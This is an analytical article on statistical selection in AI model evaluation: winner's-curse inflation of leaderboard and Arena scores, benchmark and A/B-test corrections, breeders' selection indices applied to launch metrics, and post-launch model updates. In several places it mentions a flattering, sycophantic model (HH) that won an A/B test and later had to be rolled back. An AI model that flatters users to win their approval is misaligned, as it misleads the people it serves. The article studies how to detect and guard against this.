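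### The best of many noisy scores

A candidate's measured score is its true quality plus noise. "True quality" here means the score it would get from unlimited votes or test questions, whether or not the test measures anything worthwhile. The noise averages zero for a candidate picked in advance, but it is more often positive than negative for one picked because it scored highest.

Let F(x) be the chance that a single score falls below x. If the scores are independent, the chance that all N of them fall below x is F(x) multiplied by itself N times, or F(x)^N. On average, the highest score therefore exceeds the mean by

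∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx.

On average, the highest of two or more scores exceeds the mean if the scores vary at all, as Singh and colleagues prove in an appendix to their audit of Arena. If the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the average gap is a fixed number of standard deviations for a given number of scores. Breeders call this number the selection intensity, i.

| Number of candidates | Expected lead of the best, in standard deviations |
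|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The lead grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 50 to 100 adds only a quarter of a standard deviation. Singh and colleagues use a common shortcut, √(2 ln N), which overestimates the lead for this many candidates. For 50, it gives 2.80 standard deviations instead of 2.25.

### How much of the lead is real

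The share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences is the test's *reliability*:

h² = σ_true² / (σ_true² + σ_noise²).

The symbol h² comes from breeding, where it stands for heritability. A cow may give a lot of milk because of her genes or because she had a good year, and her calves inherit only the genes. Breeders predict the result of selection with the *breeder's equation*, R = h²S, where S is how far the selected parents exceed the population's average and R is how far their offspring exceed it. *Response to Selection for continuous traits* (Houchmandzadeh, 2013) examines this equation.

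For a developer, S is the winner's measured lead over the average candidate, and R is the lead it would keep, on average, in a new test. The best of N candidates has an expected lead of S = iσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores. So

R = i h² σ.

Suppose the true scores of 27 candidates have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the noise in each measured score also has a standard deviation of 10 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1, and a reliability of 0.5, meaning that half of their variance comes from real differences between candidates. On average, the winner scores about 28 points above the average candidate, but only 14 of those points are real. The developer's choice is still 14 points better than a random pick, but announcing a 28-point advantage would be a mistake.

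Collecting four times as many votes per candidate would halve the noise to 5 points and raise the reliability to 0.8. The winner's apparent lead would shrink to 22 points, but 18 of them would be real, so the developer would choose a better model than with fewer votes.

This gives developers and the public different interests. Suppose a developer has 27,000 Arena votes to divide among variants whose true scores have a spread of 10 points. If it gives 1,000 votes to each of 27 variants, the winner is really about 13 points above average but appears 30 above. If it gives 3,000 votes to each of nine, the winner is really 12.5 points above average and appears less than 18 above. Testing 27 variants gets the developer a slightly better model, but luck inflates the score the public sees by three times as much.

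The breeder's equation depends on the normal distribution. Houchmandzadeh shows that if the true values follow another distribution, the ratio of R to S generally changes with the way the breeder selects. Suppose 26 of 27 candidates are equal, the other is 50 points better, and the noise is 10 points. The better candidate almost always wins, and nearly all of its lead is real, but the equation would attribute about half of that lead to luck. A developer therefore has less reason to doubt one very large lead than a modest one in a crowded field.

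### The dispute over Arena scores

Singh and colleagues simulated a developer that tests variants from a family with an average rating of 1,200 and publishes only the best. Their paper's summary of findings reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, but its main text and appendix report about 50 points for 20. More variants should produce a larger gain, so either at least one figure is wrong or the two come from different set-ups.

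Arena replied that the effect was only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes arrive. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, puts the true effect at roughly a tenth of the critics' figure.

Arena's figure of 11 points is easy to check roughly. For even matches against opponents of known rating, the standard error of a model's score after 3,000 votes is 347/√3,000, or about 6.3 points. The best score among 50 identical models should therefore be about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high. Ties could account for most of the difference between 14 and 11. If a third of votes were ties and each counted as half a win, the best score would be about 12 points too high on average.

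The two sides get different answers mainly because they assume different spreads among the variants. Arena simulated identical models, so the true spread was zero. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires about 65. The critics did not measure their spread, and Arena objects that they chose it arbitrarily. But Arena's spread of zero is also an assumption, and a less realistic one, since a developer has little reason to test 50 copies of the same model.

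The table shows what the normal model predicts for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

| True spread among variants | Winner's apparent lead | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 10 points | 27 | 19 | 8 |
| 20 points | 47 | 43 | 4 |

When the variants differ more in true quality, the developer gains more from testing many of them, but the winner's score is less exaggerated. Singh and colleagues call the winner's whole lead over the average "bias" and point out that part of it would remain even with unlimited votes. That part reflects voters' real preference for the winner rather than an error in its score. The paper's proof shows that the best score exceeds the average score, not that it exceeds the winner's own true quality.

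So Arena has the better argument about accuracy, since its claim that any substantial boost must come from a better model is mostly true when the spread is wide. But the critics are more persuasive about fairness. In another of their simulations, a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one because its developer can test several variants while the competitor enters only one. The ranking could then be right about the two models but mislead readers about which company generally builds better ones.

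Outsiders don't know how Meta's 27 variants differed, so neither side's figure estimates how much luck inflated the score of its experimental Maverick. But the model gives a rough upper limit. If Meta kept the best of the 27 and each had 3,000 votes, luck would have added at most about 13 points on average. With 1,000 votes each, the limit would be about 22 points.

### The Aya experiments

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real site. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that handles images as well as text, without telling Arena they were identical. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had been serious candidates for release. Each was slightly better than the other on some benchmarks.

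| Models entered | Scores | Margins of error | Models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1069 and 1052 | 19–23 and 21–22 points | 4 |
| Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1097 and 1059 | 25–29 and 18–23 points | 9 |

Arena correctly answered that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the 17-point gap has a standard error of about 15 points, and two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time.

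But the critics argued that a developer can exploit ordinary noise. By publishing the higher score, Cohere could have placed the same model above four competitors instead of below them. In theory, the better of two such scores will be about 6 points too high on average, and here it was 8.5 points above the average of the two. This pair of models is only one example of the effect, so we can't use it to estimate the usual size.

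The two larger models probably did differ in voters' eyes, even though their intervals also overlap slightly. Their 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, and chance would produce a gap that large between equal models only about 3% of the time. If a developer had chosen between them by votes, the winner's lead would probably have been partly real and partly luck, but a single comparison isn't enough to tell how much was luck.

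### Benchmarks with fixed questions

The calculations so far treat each candidate's noise as independent, which is reasonable on Arena because different variants mostly answer different people. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, analysed 135,632 public battles and found almost no correlation between the errors in the scores of models from the same company.

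On a benchmark, all candidates answer the same questions, and closely related models tend to get the same ones right. If the questions happen to suit one variant, they probably suit the related ones too, so extra variants provide fewer chances of a lucky score than independent models would. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 related variants can have the same effect as 5 to 19 independent ones.

The correlation depends on how the leaderboard combines its tests. In one experiment, five versions of a small Qwen model had a correlation of about 0.9 across all questions in two benchmarks. But the combined score gave each benchmark equal weight, and 91% of its noise came from the smaller benchmark, a set of 1,319 mathematics problems. The versions agreed much less on those problems, so the correlation between their combined scores was only 0.46. An auditor who used 0.9 would badly underestimate the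 effect of hidden variants.

Yang and Chen use these correlations to ask how large a published lead must be to be convincing. For a single model against a fixed competitor, the usual one-sided test requires a lead of 1.64 standard errors. If the developer picked the model from 27 variants, the lead must be about 2.9 standard errors if the variants are independent, but perhaps only 2.3 if they are closely related. The experimental Llama 4 model's lead in the Arena data was about one standard error, which would be too small to be convincing even if there had been no hidden variants.

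Many published leads are too small to be convincing given ordinary noise, even before accounting for hidden selection. Yang and Chen checked 394 leads between neighbouring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models. Only three were large enough to pass a test that treats each lead as a single comparison.

The winner's curse also affects rankings in which every developer enters one model, because readers pick out the top score. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. The largest overstatement was on a test with only 50 tasks.

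In a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, two systems tied for first with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues made 5,000 random draws of 268 problems each, allowing repeats within a draw, and ranked all 173 systems on each draw. They measured how far each winner's score on the draw exceeded its score on the full benchmark, averaged these differences and scaled the average to the size of the full test. The resulting correction lowered the leaders' scores by 0.9 points. The benchmark's record rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than this correction.

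Xu and colleagues checked the correction by choosing the leader on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring it on the other half. Across the 14 benchmarks, the average error in the leader's score was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. They warn that the correction can remove too much when real differences are about as large as the noise.

### Exaggerated wins in A/B tests

A company that launches only successful A/B tests will overestimate its progress for the same reason. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2019) measured this in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, using 1,026 experiments run by one product team. They split each experiment's traffic randomly into two halves and treated the second as a repeat of the first. They kept the 168 experiments in which the first half showed an effect on user engagement with a p-value below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce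 a difference that large less than one time in ten.

The second halves typically showed smaller effects than the first halves, and the drop was larger in smaller experiments. If none of the 1,026 changes had any effect, about 103 would still have passed the threshold by chance. A large share of the 168 apparent effects may therefore not have been real.

Deng and colleagues describe a correction that is the breeder's equation in another form:

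estimated true effect = measured effect × τ² / (τ² + s²),

where τ is the spread of true effects in past experiments and s is the standard error of the new result. The Meta AI candidate that received 9.7% more hearts is an example. Its standard error was about 4.6 percentage points. If such candidates' true effects had a spread of 5 points around zero, the best estimate of its gain would be about 5%, roughly half the measured figure.

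Deng and colleagues found that large effects needed proportionally less discounting than this formula gives. A few changes are real breakthroughs, so extreme true effects are more common than in a normal distribution. Teams also doubt whether old experiments are a fair guide to a new feature, and that doubt is especially reasonable for a new kind of model.

An exaggerated result can still lead to the right decision. *Evaluating A/B Testing Methodologies via Sample Splitting* (Kessler, McQueen and Rokkanen, 2025) compares launching only when a gain is statistically significant with launching whenever the corrected estimate is above zero. If true effects are normally distributed around zero with a spread equal to the noise, the paper's formula gives the second rule 2.6 times the expected total gain of the first. The second rule accepts some small losses in return for many more small gains.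 But the calculation assumes that launching is free and that the metric captures everything that matters. A developer has good reason to demand stronger evidence for a chatbot update that could harm people in ways the metric misses.

### What corrections can do

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again and report only the new result, so that luck in the first test doesn't affect the published score. If a site pools old and new votes instead, the effect of that luck shrinks as new votes come in. A 14-point boost from luck in 3,000 test votes would fall to about 8 points after 2,000 new votes, the number at which Arena proposed to lift its "provisional" label, and to about 1 point after 40,000.

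The developer also has to accept the winner's second result. If it retests the runner-up whenever that result is disappointing, and publishes whichever model does well, it is selecting on luck again.

A developer can get a similar benefit from one test by using part of the data to choose and the rest to check, but choosing with less data makes the choice worse. In the example with 27 candidates, choosing on half the votes would reduce the winner's real advantage from about 14 points to 11.5. Kessler and colleagues, who work at Amazon, show that splitting the data always involves a trade-off, because using more of it to choose makes the check less precise. A separate retest requires more votes, but only for the winner.

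Shrinkage, the correction in Deng and colleagues' formula, needs no new data. The developer can estimate the spread of its candidates' true scores by subtracting the known noise variance from the variance of their observed scores. Outsiders could do the same if they had all the scores, which is a strong argument for publishing the scores of rejected variants.

If every candidate has the same number of votes, shrinkage lowers the winner's estimated score without changing which model wins, but it can change the winner when vote counts differ. Suppose one variant scores 30 points above the average after 1,000 votes and another scores 25 above it after 4,000, and the variants' true scores have a spread of 10 points. After shrinkage, the estimates are about 14 and 19 points above the average, so the second variant is the better choice.

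Limiting entries is a less precise remedy. With a cap of three variants instead of 27, the winner's expected luck in the same example falls from 14 points to 6, but so does its real advantage. New votes are the better way to make a score accurate, because they remove the luck and leave the real gain. A cap makes more sense as a way to give companies equal chances and equal access to visitors' prompts. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask developers how many candidates they tested and whether they fixed the list before seeing results. They concede that the declared number alone would not prove that a developer had kept to the list.

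Their method also assumes a fixed list of variants. A developer that uses each round of scores to design the next variants can learn the benchmark's peculiarities, and correcting for the luckiest of N scores does not remove that advantage. New votes from the same kind of visitor would not reveal the problem either, because the model really has become better at pleasing those visitors.

All these corrections estimate how a model would do if the developer repeated the same test, but they can't show whether the test measures the right thing. If OpenAI had repeated HH's A/B test on new users, the flattering model would very probably have won again, and the extra data would only have made the company more confident in its choice.

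## Combining many metrics in one decision: the selection index

A sycophancy score might have led OpenAI to reject HH. But a developer that adds metrics soon has candidates that score better on some metrics and worse on others, so it has to decide how much each one counts. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves et al., 2025) reports that people at large technology companies usually decide this in a launch review. Animal and plant breeders, who have had the same problem for much longer, use a *selection index*, a weighted sum of measurements whose weights are chosen to maximize the expected gain in overall merit.

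### Three ways to select on several traits

A dairy farmer wants cows that give plenty of milk, stay healthy and get pregnant easily, but has only noisy records of each trait. An AI developer similarly has only noisy test scores.

In *tandem selection*, breeders select for one trait at a time, such as milk yield for several generations and then fertility. This is slow, and if the traits conflict, selecting for the second undoes part of the gain in the first. Suppose n traits are uncorrelated, equally valuable and equally easy to measure. Selecting on an index improves each trait by 1/√n as much as selecting on that trait alone would. But it improves all n at once, so the total gain per generation is √n times that of tandem selection, or twice as much with four traits.

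In *independent culling*, the breeder sets a minimum level for every trait, like a pass mark on each of several tests, and drops any animal that misses one. An index can keep an animal that narrowly misses one minimum if it is good enough on other traits. *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection* (Cerón-Rojas and Crossa, 2022) reports that several comparisons found larger gains from the index than from either alternative, at least when the traits are roughly normally distributed.

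Minimum levels can do nearly as well if the breeder sets them correctly. Batista, Gaynor and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term comparison between index selection and optimal independent culling in plant breeding*, simulated a crop with two conflicting traits over 20 cycles of selection. In each cycle, the breeder chose 50 parents from 5,000 plants. Culling with the best possible minimum levels, recalculated every cycle, matched the index in almost every scenario. The index did better, by 4%, only when the measurements were nearly perfect.

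When one trait was worth five times as much as the other, the index was 310% more efficient than equally strict cuts on both traits at turning genetic diversity into gain. In that case, the best cut on the less valuable trait kept 99% of the plants. A developer that sets equally strict pass marks on a major metric and a minor one could waste much of its selection in the same way.

To find the right minimum levels, a breeder needs to know how much each trait is worth, which is the same information an index requires. Batista and colleagues suspect that most plant breeders set their levels by intuition. But culling spares the breeder from measuring every trait on every plant. AI developers save money the same way when they run cheap benchmarks on many candidates and A/B tests on a few.

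Breeders also combine the two methods in a *multi-stage index*. At each stage, the index includes everything measured so far, so an early score still counts after the breeder has used it to eliminate candidates. A developer that picks finalists by benchmark and then chooses among them by A/B test alone ignores useful information in the benchmark scores.

### How the index sets its weights

Smith published the method for plants in 1936, and Hazel developed it for animals in 1943. It starts with a definition of overall merit, H:

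H = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + …

Here g₁ is the true value of the first trait and a₁ is what a one-unit improvement in it is worth. Breeders usually express a in money. They can't observe g, so they predict H from the measurements x with an index, I:

I = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The values a describe what the breeder wants, and the weights b describe how much each measurement should count. The two can differ greatly. A valuable trait may need little weight if its measurement is noisy, and a worthless trait may need a lot if it can be measured precisely and helps to predict a valuable one.

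The calculation needs two matrices, or tables of numbers, called G and P. G holds the variances of the traits' true values and the covariances between them, which show how much the traits rise and fall together. P holds the same quantities for the measurements. If the measurement noise is unrelated to the true values, P is G plus the variances and covariances of the noise.

With every quantity expressed as a difference from its average, the expected squared error of the prediction is

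E(H − I)² = a′Ga − 2b′Ga + b′Pb.

The mark ′ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that b′Pb is a single number, the variance of the index. The error is smallest where its derivative with respect to b is zero, which gives Pb = Ga, or

b = P⁻¹Ga.

The same weights maximise the expected gain in merit from choosing the candidates with the highest index. That gain is

R = i × b′Ga / √(b′Pb),

where i is the selection intensity. With the best weights it simplifies to i√(b′Pb). If there is only one trait, P⁻¹G is its reliability and the formula becomes the breeder's equation.

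Smith found the weights by maximising the gain. According to Cerón-Rojas and Crossa, Cochran first pointed out that the resulting index is also the best linear prediction of merit. Breeders still use the formula. *Integrating multivariate selection indices with weighted rank aggregation*, for instance, uses it to pick drought-tolerant poplars.

### A launch choice with two metrics

Suppose a developer cares only about lasting benefit to users. It measures engagement precisely in an A/B test and estimates benefit with a noisy survey. In this invented example, true engagement has a variance of 4 across the developer's candidates, true benefit has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is 0.5. Noise adds 1 to the variance of measured engagement and 4 to the variance of measured benefit, so both measurements have a variance of 5.

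Since only benefit has value, a₁ is 0 and a₂ is 1. The condition Pb = Ga then becomes two equations:

5b₁ + b₂ = 1

b₁ + 5b₂ = 1

The survey and engagement both get a weight of 1/6, although the developer places no value on engagement itself, because here a precise measurement of a related trait is as informative as a noisy measurement of benefit. The index is expected to raise benefit by 0.58i, compared with 0.45i for either metric alone. When the developer picks the best of ten candidates, i is 1.54, so the expected gain is 0.89 points with the index and 0.69 with either metric alone.

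The two metrics tie because of a rule for *indirect selection*, choosing on one trait to improve another. Morota, Jarquin and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical methods for the quantitative genetic analysis of high-throughput phenotyping data*, give the condition for it to beat direct selection:

i_Y × h_Y × r > i_X × h_X.

X is the trait the breeder wants, Y is the substitute, h is the square root of reliability, and r is the correlation between the true values. In the example, engagement has an h of 0.89 and an r of 0.5, which multiply to 0.45. The survey's h is also 0.45, so the two metrics work equally well when they are measured for the same number of candidates. If the developer could measure engagement for ten candidates but survey the users of only three, choosing on engagement would gain 0.69 points of benefit and choosing on the survey only 0.38.

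Now suppose that the more engaging candidates are slightly worse for users, with a covariance of −0.5 instead of 1. The equations become

5b₁ − 0.5b₂ = −0.5

−0.5b₁ + 5b₂ = 1

and the weights are −0.08 for engagement and 0.19 for the survey. If two candidates have the same survey result, the developer should now prefer the less engaging one.

| Selection criterion | Change in benefit, covariance 1 | Change in benefit, covariance −0.5 |
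|---|---|---|
| Engagement alone | +0.45i | −0.22i |
| Survey alone | +0.45i | +0.45i |
| Index | +0.58i | +0.48i |

A developer that chose on engagement alone would make its users worse off, and testing more candidates would increase the harm. The most engaging of ten candidates would be 0.34 points below average in benefit, and the most engaging of 100 would be 0.56 points below, though both would have excellent engagement results.

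For much of the twentieth century, American breeders selected Holsteins mainly for milk. Yields rose enormously, but cows became harder to get pregnant, partly because the genes that raise milk yield tend to lower fertility. The US Department of Agriculture's main economic index covered only milk and its components until 1994, when a new version added udder health and the length of a cow's productive life. The department added fertility in 2003. In the foreword to *Linear Selection Indices in Modern Plant Breeding* (Céron-Rojas and Crossa, 2018), Daniel Gianola includes health, reproduction and life-span in a dairy cow's merit, as well as milk.

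Farmers had always wanted fertile cows, but the selection criterion left out fertility, and adding it took decades. An AI developer can change its criterion much faster, but only after someone notices what is missing.

### Restricted indexes and guardrail metrics

Even a well-built index can change a trait the breeder wanted to leave alone. *Combining genomic prediction and multi-trait indices through stochastic simulations* simulates 30 years of breeding a crop for higher yield and fewer chalky grains, while trying to keep plant height fairly stable. The Smith–Hazel index raised median height to about 6.0 on the simulation's scale. The Pesek–Baker index, which is designed to achieve gains the breeder specifies in advance, raised it to about 4.2. It also produced slightly more grain but reduced chalkiness less.

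A *restricted index* deals with this by finding the best weights that leave the expected true value of a chosen trait unchanged. *Evaluation criterion for response to selection with constraint* credits the idea to Kempthorne and Nordskog, who published it in 1959. If c is the protected trait's column in G, the weights have to satisfy c′b = 0. The solution starts with the ordinary weights and subtracts the part that would move the protected trait:

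b_R = b − P⁻¹c (c′b) / (c′P⁻¹c).

In the example with a covariance of −0.5, if the company values only engagement, the ordinary index raises engagement by 1.79i and lowers benefit by 0.23i. If the company requires benefit to stay level, the formula gives engagement twice the weight of the survey, and engagement rises by 1.56i. The company therefore gives up about an eighth of the engagement it could have gained in order to protect users. That seems a small loss, though the figure depends on the invented covariances. According to Cerón-Rojas and Crossa, each further restriction makes the index a poorer predictor of merit.

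A restricted index resembles a guardrail metric, since both protect a trait that pursuing the main goal might damage. But the index protects the trait only on average, over many selections. Its score is uninformative about the protected trait, so the winner's true value for that trait varies as much as a randomly picked candidate's. In the example, there is about a 16% chance that the winner is more than a point below average. A breeder can tolerate this because the strengths and weaknesses of 50 parents average out, but a developer that releases one model to everybody has no other selections to offset a bad one.

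A guardrail metric is measured on the particular model that the developer is about to release, but measurement error limits how well it works. The survey in the example has noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. Suppose a candidate's true benefit is 1 point lower than the current model's. If the developer blocks only statistically significant falls, using the usual one-sided 5% test, it will catch this candidate about 13% of the time. If it blocks every measured fall, it will catch the candidate 69% of the time but also reject half of the candidates that are no worse than the current model.

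A developer could use both methods, choosing with weights that don't favour harmful candidates and then checking the winner against a guardrail. The check needs a fairly large test, because finding no significant fall in the guardrail metric means very little if the test was unlikely to detect one.

### Proxies for a north star

Technology companies have arrived at nearly the same mathematics through A/B testing. Their *north star metric* is the outcome they ultimately want to improve, such as subscriber retention. It often changes too slowly or too little to detect in a short test, so they use a *proxy metric* that responds sooner or more clearly.

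The most sensitive metrics tend to be the least relevant to the long-term goal. Zito and colleagues compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system. The more often a metric showed a significant effect, the less its movements matched the long-term movements of the north star, the metric that represents the goal. The north star's short-term value matched best but was the least sensitive. By combining metrics, the team found proxies that were eight times as sensitive as the north star and consistently moved in the same direction as it.

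Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, look for the weights w that make a combined proxy follow the long-term outcome most closely. They maximise

w′c / √(w′(Λ + Ξ)w).

Λ contains the variances and covariances of the proxies' true effects, Ξ contains those of the noise, and c contains each proxy's covariance with the true long-term effect. This is Smith's problem with Λ + Ξ in place of P and c in place of Ga, except that Tripuraneni and colleagues don't allow negative weights.

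Tripuraneni and colleagues estimated these quantities from 307 past A/B tests on a recommendation system. The main difficulty was that a test measures all its metrics on the same people. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, its clicks and return visits will both be high, even if the change under test did nothing. For many of the proxies, the noise had a correlation of about 0.6 with the noise in the long-term outcome. An analyst who only correlated past results could easily mistake this shared noise for a real connection, so the team used a statistical model to separate the two.

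On tests held back from the fitting, the combined proxy had an estimated correlation of 0.30 with the true long-term effect, compared with 0.28 for an earlier way of combining the same metrics and 0.26 for the best single metric. If the effects are normally distributed around zero, a correlation of 0.30 means that the proxy gets the direction of the effect right about 60% of the time. That is useful to a company that runs hundreds of tests, but only slightly better than chance for any single launch.

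Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, considers a company that can measure the north star during the test, but only imprecisely. Chou, who works at Netflix, assumes that the company launches a change if the weighted sum of the metrics is significantly above zero. For large enough tests, the best weights are approximately proportional to

(Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ.

Σ is the covariance of the true effects, Γ is each metric's covariance with the north star, 2Ω/n is the noise with n users in each group, and z is the threshold for significance. If the company launches whenever the sum is above zero, z is 0 and the formula is exactly b = P⁻¹Ga. At the usual one-sided threshold, z is 1.645, so the formula multiplies the noise by 3.7, which shifts weight towards precise metrics.

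In the earlier example with a covariance of 1, engagement and the survey had equal weights. Chou's approximation would give engagement 69% of the weight, and the exact solution gives it about 75%. A developer that requires statistical significance out of caution, and chooses the weights that work best under that rule, would therefore give engagement more weight. Chou acknowledges that a strict threshold can favour precise metrics over ones more closely aligned with the goal.

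Chou applied the method to 15 Netflix tests with 50 variants, using plays as the north star and clicks as the proxy. About 60% of the variants significantly affected clicks, but only about 25% significantly affected plays.

| Users in each group | Weight on clicks | Weight on plays |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 2 million | 100% | 0% |
| 5 million (the typical test) | 52% | 48% |
| 25 million (the largest tests) | about 10% | about 90% |

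The blend had a higher expected return than either metric alone at every test size. Chou calculated these returns from a model fitted to the same tests, so they don't show that Netflix made better decisions with the blend.

Chou's simulations also show that when a company relies on an imperfect proxy alone, larger tests make it more likely to launch changes that have no effect on the north star. A larger test measures the proxy more precisely, so it detects more changes that raise only the proxy.

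Like Tripuraneni and colleagues, Chou drops any metric whose weight is negative, partly to keep the result easy to interpret. In the example with a covariance of −0.5, this would leave only the survey and reduce the gain in benefit from 0.48i to 0.45i. The loss is small, but the developer can no longer treat high engagement as a warning.

### How well the method suits AI models

No AI developer is publicly known to choose its models with a selection index. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 launch describes people weighing many results, without any formula. OpenAI's training software weights several reward signals, but to score individual answers rather than whole models. Li and colleagues' predictor at Meta is closer to a selection index because it combines several features to rank candidates, but it predicts only engagement. Several members of Tripuraneni's team work at Google DeepMind,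 though their experiments concerned recommendations rather than language models.

A developer that wanted to build a selection index would first need the data. *The genetic basis for constructing selection indexes* (Hazel, 1943) lists what a breeder has to know: the economic value, standard deviation and heritability of each trait, and the measured and genetic correlations between every pair of traits. A breeder needs eight numbers for two traits. A developer with a dozen metrics, about as many as Meta tracked for its character chatbots, would need 168.

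Few developers have enough launches to estimate so many numbers. OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o would be far too few. If two metrics had a correlation of 0.5 across five launches, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to nearly 1, even if every measurement were perfect. With 307 launches, the range would be about 0.41 to 0.58. Tests of rejected candidates can provide more data. A company with as many comparisons as Li and colleagues had at Meta could probably estimate how its engagement metrics relate to each other, but not how they relate to users' benefit unless it had measured benefit in the same tests.

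The relationships also change. Suppose the developer in the example calculated its equal weights when the covariance was 1, and the covariance has since fallen to −0.5. The old index now raises benefit by only 0.17i, and the developer would gain far more by ignoring engagement and using the survey alone. Tripuraneni and colleagues warn that their method may work poorly where conditions shift a lot, and AI developers change their training methods constantly. For instance, if a team starts rewarding engagement in training, its new candidates may be engaging for different reasons than earlier ones.

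Selection itself can change the relationships between traits. In simulations by Batista and colleagues, 20 cycles of index selection made the conflict between the two traits 17% worse when measurements were poor and 64% worse when they were nearly perfect. Culling worsened it only about half as much. This is partly because plants selected for a high total tend to be strong in one trait or the other, so strength in one starts to go with weakness in the other. Models that a developer picks as finalists by total score will tend to show the same pattern, so covariances estimated from finalists alone would exaggerate the conflict.

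An index can't give weight to a trait that nobody measures, but selecting on the index can still change that trait. Suppose the candidates in the first example also differ in flattery, which has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 1 with engagement and 0 with benefit. The index best for benefit would make the winner more flattering by 0.29i, or 0.44 points when the developer chooses among ten candidates. If the developer measured flattery and gave it a negative value, the formula would account for it. Without that measurement, even perfectly calculated weights would not have stopped HH.

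No amount of data can settle the values in a, and the company's investors and users would probably choose different ones. Suppose the covariance is again −0.5 and the company wants both engagement and benefit. If it values a point of engagement at more than about 55% of a point of benefit, the best index for the company makes its users worse off. If it values the two equally, benefit falls by 0.12i.

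Breeders also have trouble setting these values, even though products such as milk have market prices. Cerón-Rojas and Crossa note that there is no general method for setting them, and that they vary over time and between places. Some breeders avoid setting them. *Strategies for implementing genomic selection in a public soybean breeding program* bases the weights for yield, oil and protein on how much each trait varies genetically, instead of on what it is worth. A developer that puts all its metrics on a common scale and averages them is doing something similar, and is still making a judgement about what matters, but without discussing it.

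The best argument for an index is that it makes a company write down its trade-offs, such as how many extra daily users would justify a given rise in sycophancy. Its own staff, if nobody else, can then challenge the number. When managers weigh the same results informally, as they did with HH, it is much harder to tell what they valued.

Some harms should not be included in the sum, because an index lets extra merit in one trait make up for slight defects in another, which Céron-Rojas and Crossa describe as a main characteristic of the method. This is sensible for milk and udder shape, but a model that helps people make biological weapons does not become acceptable by being better at coding. The formula also assumes that each extra unit of a trait is worth the same as the last. Gianola calls this "somewhat naïve", since returns can diminish and the value of one trait can depend on another.

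A developer could apply its blocking safety tests first and use an index only to choose among the candidates that pass. This avoids two problems with giving a severe harm an enormous negative weight in the index. If all the candidates are safe, small random differences in their safety scores would outweigh real differences in quality. A dangerous candidate could also still rank first if its advantage on other metrics were large enough.

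## Updating, replacing and retiring released models

After launching a model, a developer can revise it, make another model the default, go back to an older version or shut a model down. The developer now has evidence that tests before launch could not have provided.

### What a developer learns after launch

OpenAI often releases models in stages. According to *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, in September 2026 the company first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and added monitoring that could pause a conversation if the model might have misread its instructions. Smaller changes spread faster. For example, Hall reports in *OpenAI just updated how ChatGPT’s most-used model works again, details here* that a June 2026 update to that model was due to reach paying users one day before free users.

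A day is long enough to notice a server fault or an outcry, but not much else. Unlike in an A/B test, the first group also isn't a random sample. If subscribers complain more than free users do, the model may be worse, or subscribers may be harder to please.

The main advantage of a full launch is its size. If a fault occurs once in a million conversations, an A/B test with 500,000 conversations has a 61% chance of missing it, whereas a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases daily. Developers would still need automated monitoring to find them at that scale.

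In June 2025 OpenAI deployed a new version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, intended only to improve the length of answers. It withdrew the version less than a week later because its monitoring tools had detected more content flags. Finding a fault this way is better than having users notice it first, as they did before the April 2025 rollback of GPT-4o, but monitoring tools detect only the faults that somebody has thought to look for.

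Developers can also change a released model's behaviour without changing its weights. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on an answer at its Standard and Light settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It unintentionally reduced the Extended setting too, and didn't restore it until 4 February, when it explained the changes in a release note. In the meantime, people who had chosen Extended for their hardest questions got less reasoning than they had asked for, though the model's name stayed the same.

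Programmers who use a model through the API can avoid some unannounced changes by requesting a dated version, called a *snapshot*. If they use a name such as "latest" instead, the developer can point it at a new model at any time. ModelsLab, a vendor that stands to gain when Google's customers are unhappy, writes that Google switched one of its "latest" names to a new model in March 2026 without warning. A snapshot stays the same until the developer retires it.

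### The two retirements of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and the next day Sam Altman announced that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. In his post, which Willison (2025) reproduces, Altman added that OpenAI would "watch usage" to decide how long to offer older models.

OpenAI (2026) later explained that some Plus and Pro subscribers wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. An A/B test would probably have missed much of this, because it doesn't measure how people react to losing a model they have talked to every day for a year.

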